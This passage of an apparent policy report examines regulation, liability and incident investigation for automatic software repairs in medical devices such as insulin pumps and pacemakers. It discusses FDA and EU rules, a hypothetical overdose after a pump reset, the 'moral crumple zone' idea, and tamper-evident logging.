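| Machinery Regulation | The repair must stay within fixed safety limits | The same limits apply, and the machine must log new versions of safety software |
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Acceptable for simple fallbacks, but discouraged from level 2 if it rearranges a running system | Discouraged from level 2 if AI corrects the fault |
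| IEC 62304 | The manufacturer tests the reset during development | The manufacturer approves a change request and verifies the patch |

When a device can only choose from a fixed menu of repairs, nearly all the scrutiny comes before it goes on sale. That scrutiny works only if someone examines the repairs as carefully as the treatment the device delivers. Boston Scientific's pacemakers entered Safety Mode as designed, which did not count as a change to the device, so no rule about changes would have applied.

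The FDA may require a plan with statistical tests before a manufacturer retrains a monitor to give fewer false alarms, while a patch to a pump's dosing code may need no submission if the manufacturer concludes that it only restores the specification. This exemption depends on the patch having no other effect, yet changing or breaking normal behaviour was the most common error in the AI-written patches that Team Atlanta reviewed. If a manufacturer lets the same software write a patch and classify it as "solely security", nobody checks that the patch has no other effect.

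Quality rules may also conflict with automatic changes. The FDA will consider plans under which software makes changes on its own, but in its 2024 guidance it reminds manufacturers that they must review and approve design changes. The quality regulation in force since February 2026 incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that also requires approval before a design change takes effect. There is no conflict if approving the plan counts as approving every change that passes the plan's tests. The FDA could remove the doubt by stating this explicitly.

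In Europe, the AI Act may treat a model's retraining as a predetermined change that needs no reassessment, while a notified body still has to approve it under the medical device rules. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the device rules have no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes more common ground between the US and the EU, since regulators in both can assess planned changes in advance. That similarity helps only if both sets of EU rules accept the same plan.

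Most of these rules also cover only the product itself. The AI Act's oversight duties apply to an AI system that chooses a pump's resets, but not clearly to a coding agent that writes the pump's firmware for the manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts the pump but not an ordinary tablet or server that it relies on, and those may install security updates by default. Such an update could interrupt treatment even if the hospital complied with every rule for the medical device, much as network and server changes stopped Baxter's pumps.

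## Who answers for an automatic repair that injures someone?

A repair can comply with every rule on design changes and still hurt a patient. Being accountable for the injury can mean being able to explain what happened, having to correct the fault, or having to compensate the patient. These responsibilities often fall on different people. For example, a manufacturer can settle a lawsuit without explaining the fault, and a hospital engineer who understands the fault may have no power to correct it.

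### An overdose after a reset

In a hypothetical case, a hospital supplies an insulin pump to a woman with diabetes, and her doctor sets the background rate to 0.4 units an hour. At 2 a.m. the pump's dosing controller freezes. The repair software, which the manufacturer bought from another company, resets the controller to its factory default of 1 unit an hour. By 8 a.m. the woman has received 3.6 units more than her doctor prescribed, and she has a seizure.

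| Party | What it can explain | What it must correct | When it may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Why the pump has this default, and how engineers tested it | The default, on every pump | If the pump was defective |
| Repair software supplier | Why the software chose a reset | Its own software, through the manufacturer | If its software was defective |
| Hospital | How staff set up the pump and trained the patient | Its procedures and its other pumps | If it was careless, for example by ignoring a safety notice |
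| Clinician | What rate the patient needed, and why | This patient's treatment | If the care fell below professional standards |
| Patient | What she noticed, and which alarms sounded | Nothing | Never, but carelessness may reduce her compensation |

The manufacturer bears the most responsibility. It accepted a default that could harm some patients, it could have made the pump reload the prescribed rate, and only it can correct every pump. Carreon-Rascon and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their simulated pump.

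### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and those expectations are especially high for life-sustaining medical devices. A warning in the manual about factory defaults would not be enough to make a dangerous pump legally safe.

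Software is a product in its own right, whether it runs on the pump or in the cloud, so the supplier of the repair software is also a manufacturer. If the supplier and the pump manufacturer are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the pump's design or the pump manufacturer's instructions. Here it could argue that its software correctly restored a default that someone else had chosen.

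A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, and it keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. It also remains liable for harmful behaviour that a device learns after the sale. A hospital that wrote its own patch for a pump without the manufacturer's consent could become liable as a manufacturer if the patch substantially modified the pump, but a technician who only restored the prescribed settings would not.

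A missing security update can also make a manufacturer liable. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act does for products such as industrial controllers. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, links the two laws. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. But if the manufacturer supplied the update and the pump's owner did not install it, the manufacturer is not liable for the missing update. If the owner is a hospital, the patient may have to sue it under national law and prove carelessness. Hospitals often take months to install updates, so some patients could face a much harder claim.

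Patients rarely have the technical records they need to prove a defect. Once a patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the pump was defective if the manufacturer does not comply or if the pump lacks logging that the law requires. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as it may with an AI system, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The law firm Freshfields considers the wording on disclosure "rather unclear", so courts will have to settle how much evidence makes a claim plausible.

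The directive also covers a worker whom a faulty industrial controller injures, but not damage to the plant's own equipment.

### Pre-emption in the United States

Injured patients in the US mostly sue under state law, and whether they have a case can depend on how the FDA allowed the device onto the market. Under a 1976 federal law, quoted by National Law Review, states may not impose safety requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, a bar known as federal pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the leading case according to Expert Institute, the Supreme Court applied the bar to a device with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. The FDA has examined the design of such a device, and the manufacturer may not change it without permission, so a jury that found the design unsafe would in effect be imposing a different requirement.

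Devices that the FDA cleared because they resemble an existing product generally lack this protection. Some insulin pumps have premarket approval and others do not. If the pump in the invented case has premarket approval, the patient probably cannot sue the manufacturer over the default, because the FDA approved that setting with the rest of the design. She could still sue if the manufacturer had broken the FDA's requirements, for example by shipping the pump with a different default from the approved one. The same injury could therefore lead to strict liability in Europe and no claim against the manufacturer in the US.

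The law is less clear when a device changes after approval. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that a device that changes significantly as it learns might become a different product from the one the FDA approved, and that its manufacturer might then lose the protection. One called the question "a gray area". Bexis (2019), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, argued that pre-emption will apply as long as the FDA regulates these devices through premarket approval.

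Congress has since authorised predetermined change control plans, which strengthen Bexis's argument because the FDA approves the planned changes in advance. But the agency approves only a method and its limits, and never examines the version that injures someone. A manufacturer seems to have a good argument for protection if it followed its plan exactly, but a poor one if it skipped a required test, because the patient can then say that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* lists liability for harm by adaptive algorithms among the unresolved questions.

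### The 2026 dispute over generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

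Providers had made a similar case in 2025, when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use. According to MedTech Dive, the American Hospital Association wrote that hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in opaque models and that some rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor them. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring. The American Medical Association has separately called for limits on doctors' liability for AI errors.

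Industry groups mostly accept that manufacturers have duties but resist new ones. In 2025 the trade group AdvaMed said that existing quality rules were adequate, while the Medical Device Manufacturers Association conceded that models that update themselves might need special monitoring. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to consider the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer when it assesses a device's risk. This is reasonable if the reviewer can catch the device's errors, but otherwise the manufacturer would get credit for a safeguard that does very little.

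The telemedicine lobby ATA Action also supports manufacturer accountability, but it wants the FDA to compare each device with the care patients would actually get without it (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In some rural areas, that means waiting several months or getting no care at all.

Covington explains that, under the FDA's paper, the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device even if that device depends on another company's general-purpose model. The model's developer could voluntarily file information about it with the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

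These arguments are mainly about who must test, monitor and correct a device. Digital Health Insights points out that liability for harm remains unclear, and courts and legislatures, not the FDA, decide most questions of compensation. Providers are right that a hospital can seldom inspect a device's code or model, though they also have an interest in moving responsibility to manufacturers. Hospitals still have duties that a manufacturer cannot perform, such as keeping track of which ward has which pump.

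### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what doctors fear: people can blame an automated system's failure on a person who had little control over it. She named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the nearest operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

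Someone who approves repairs in name only can easily end up in this position. In a variation of the invented case, the patient is in hospital and the pump displays "Controller fault. Reset now?" to a nurse. The screen does not show that the rate will change, and refusing would leave the patient without insulin. The nurse presses "yes", and the log records the reset as "authorised by nurse". If the hospital's investigation ends with that entry, the nurse fits Elish's description.

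An approver is in a moral crumple zone when they could not recognise the danger or act on it, and others blame them anyway. If the screen had shown both rates and offered a button to restore the prescribed one, the nurse would have had real control, and some of the blame would be fair. An engineer who had two days and a test pump but approved a patch without running it would not be in a moral crumple zone either.

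Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so manufacturers can foresee that many approvals will be nominal. Under the European Union's directive, foreseeable use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration, and a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. This protects the patient's claim, but the hospital can still discipline the nurse. In the US, pre-emption could make the nurse's position worse, because a patient who cannot sue the manufacturer can sue only the hospital and its staff.

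### What an investigator needs

A log entry that gives only the approver's name invites this kind of blame. An adequate record of the invented reset would look more like this:

| Item | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fault data | Controller stopped responding at 02:00, with sensor readings from the previous hour | Whether the pump needed a repair |
| Versions before and after | Software 4.1 before and after; rate 0.4 before, 1.0 after | What changed |
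| Alternatives considered | Reload saved settings (not available in this version); stop and sound an alarm | Whether the pump had a safer option |
| Authorisation | Reset rule 12, which a named engineer approved in March | Who made the decision, and whether the rule covered this case |
| Result | Controller working at 02:00:05; glucose dangerously low at 05:30 | Whether the repair helped the patient |

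The software version is the same before and after the reset, so a log of version numbers alone would show no change. Similarly, a log that stopped at 02:00:05 would show a successful repair.

If a neural network chose the reset, the log can include the score it gave each option, but investigators can't tell from the scores why it chose the reset. They would need the exact model and its inputs to rerun the decision. If each patient's pump has adapted its own model, the manufacturer would have to keep a copy of every version that made a repair.

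The record also has to last until a claim is brought, because a court can only order a manufacturer to disclose evidence that it still has. Claims under the EU directive can generally begin up to ten years after a product goes on the market, but the Machinery Regulation only requires data on safety decisions to be kept for at least one year.

### Tamper-evident logs

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the log. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different one. In a tamper-evident log, each fingerprint depends on the one before:

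hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes the rate in the fifth entry from 1.0 to 0.4, the fingerprints from that entry onwards no longer match.

Someone with full control of the pump could alter an entry in its log and hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints. The pump therefore needs to send its latest fingerprint regularly to an organisation that the manufacturer does not control. Even then, the fingerprints reveal only changes made after an entry was recorded. If a faulty pump records a wrong dose as correct, the fingerprints will not reveal the error.

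Small implants have little power or memory for these records. A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, and the device needs to keep only the latest one, but the fault data take much more space. If an implant records six two-byte readings a second for an hour around each repair, it needs about 43 kilobytes per repair, and 512 kilobytes of memory would hold the data from about 12 repairs. A device stuck in a cycle of resets could overwrite the record of the first fault, which is often the most useful one. Engineers could reserve space for that record and keep only short summaries of later repairs.

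Sending fingerprints also uses battery power, and in the Accolade pacemakers, radio communication could trigger Safety Mode. An implant that connects only at clinic visits might leave months of entries without outside protection. Logging can also cause faults, as it did in Baxter's earlier infusion pumps, so engineers have to test it as carefully as the rest of the device.

### Incident reports and what they miss

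A good log on one pump protects other patients only if someone reports the injury. In the US, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if repeated. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. In the EU, manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time if someone has died.

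US hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that hurts nobody. If a nurse noticed the wrong rate after ten minutes and corrected it, the manufacturer might never hear about the reset, even though a report could have prevented the next overdose. Automatic repair can widen this gap, because a sensor that recovers by itself twenty times may give nobody a reason to complain before it fails. Pumps could send the manufacturer a count of their repairs, including the successful ones.

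Staff may also fail to connect an injury with a repair. Low blood glucose is common in people who take insulin, so a doctor might attribute the seizure to a missed meal and never download the log. Even when someone complains, the company may not pass the complaint on, as happened when React Health cancelled complaints about its breathing machines. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to add risks specific to AI to its incident reports. According to MedTech Dive, Andrea Downing of the patient group the Light Collective told the agency that the usual measures rarely capture burdens such as extra visits, delayed care and confusion. A question on every report form about recent updates and automatic repairs would help investigators find a pattern across hospitals.

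US employers must report a work-related death to the workplace safety regulator within eight hours, but they do not have to say whether a controller had recently repaired itself. Without that information, an investigator may examine the operator's actions without asking what the controller changed.
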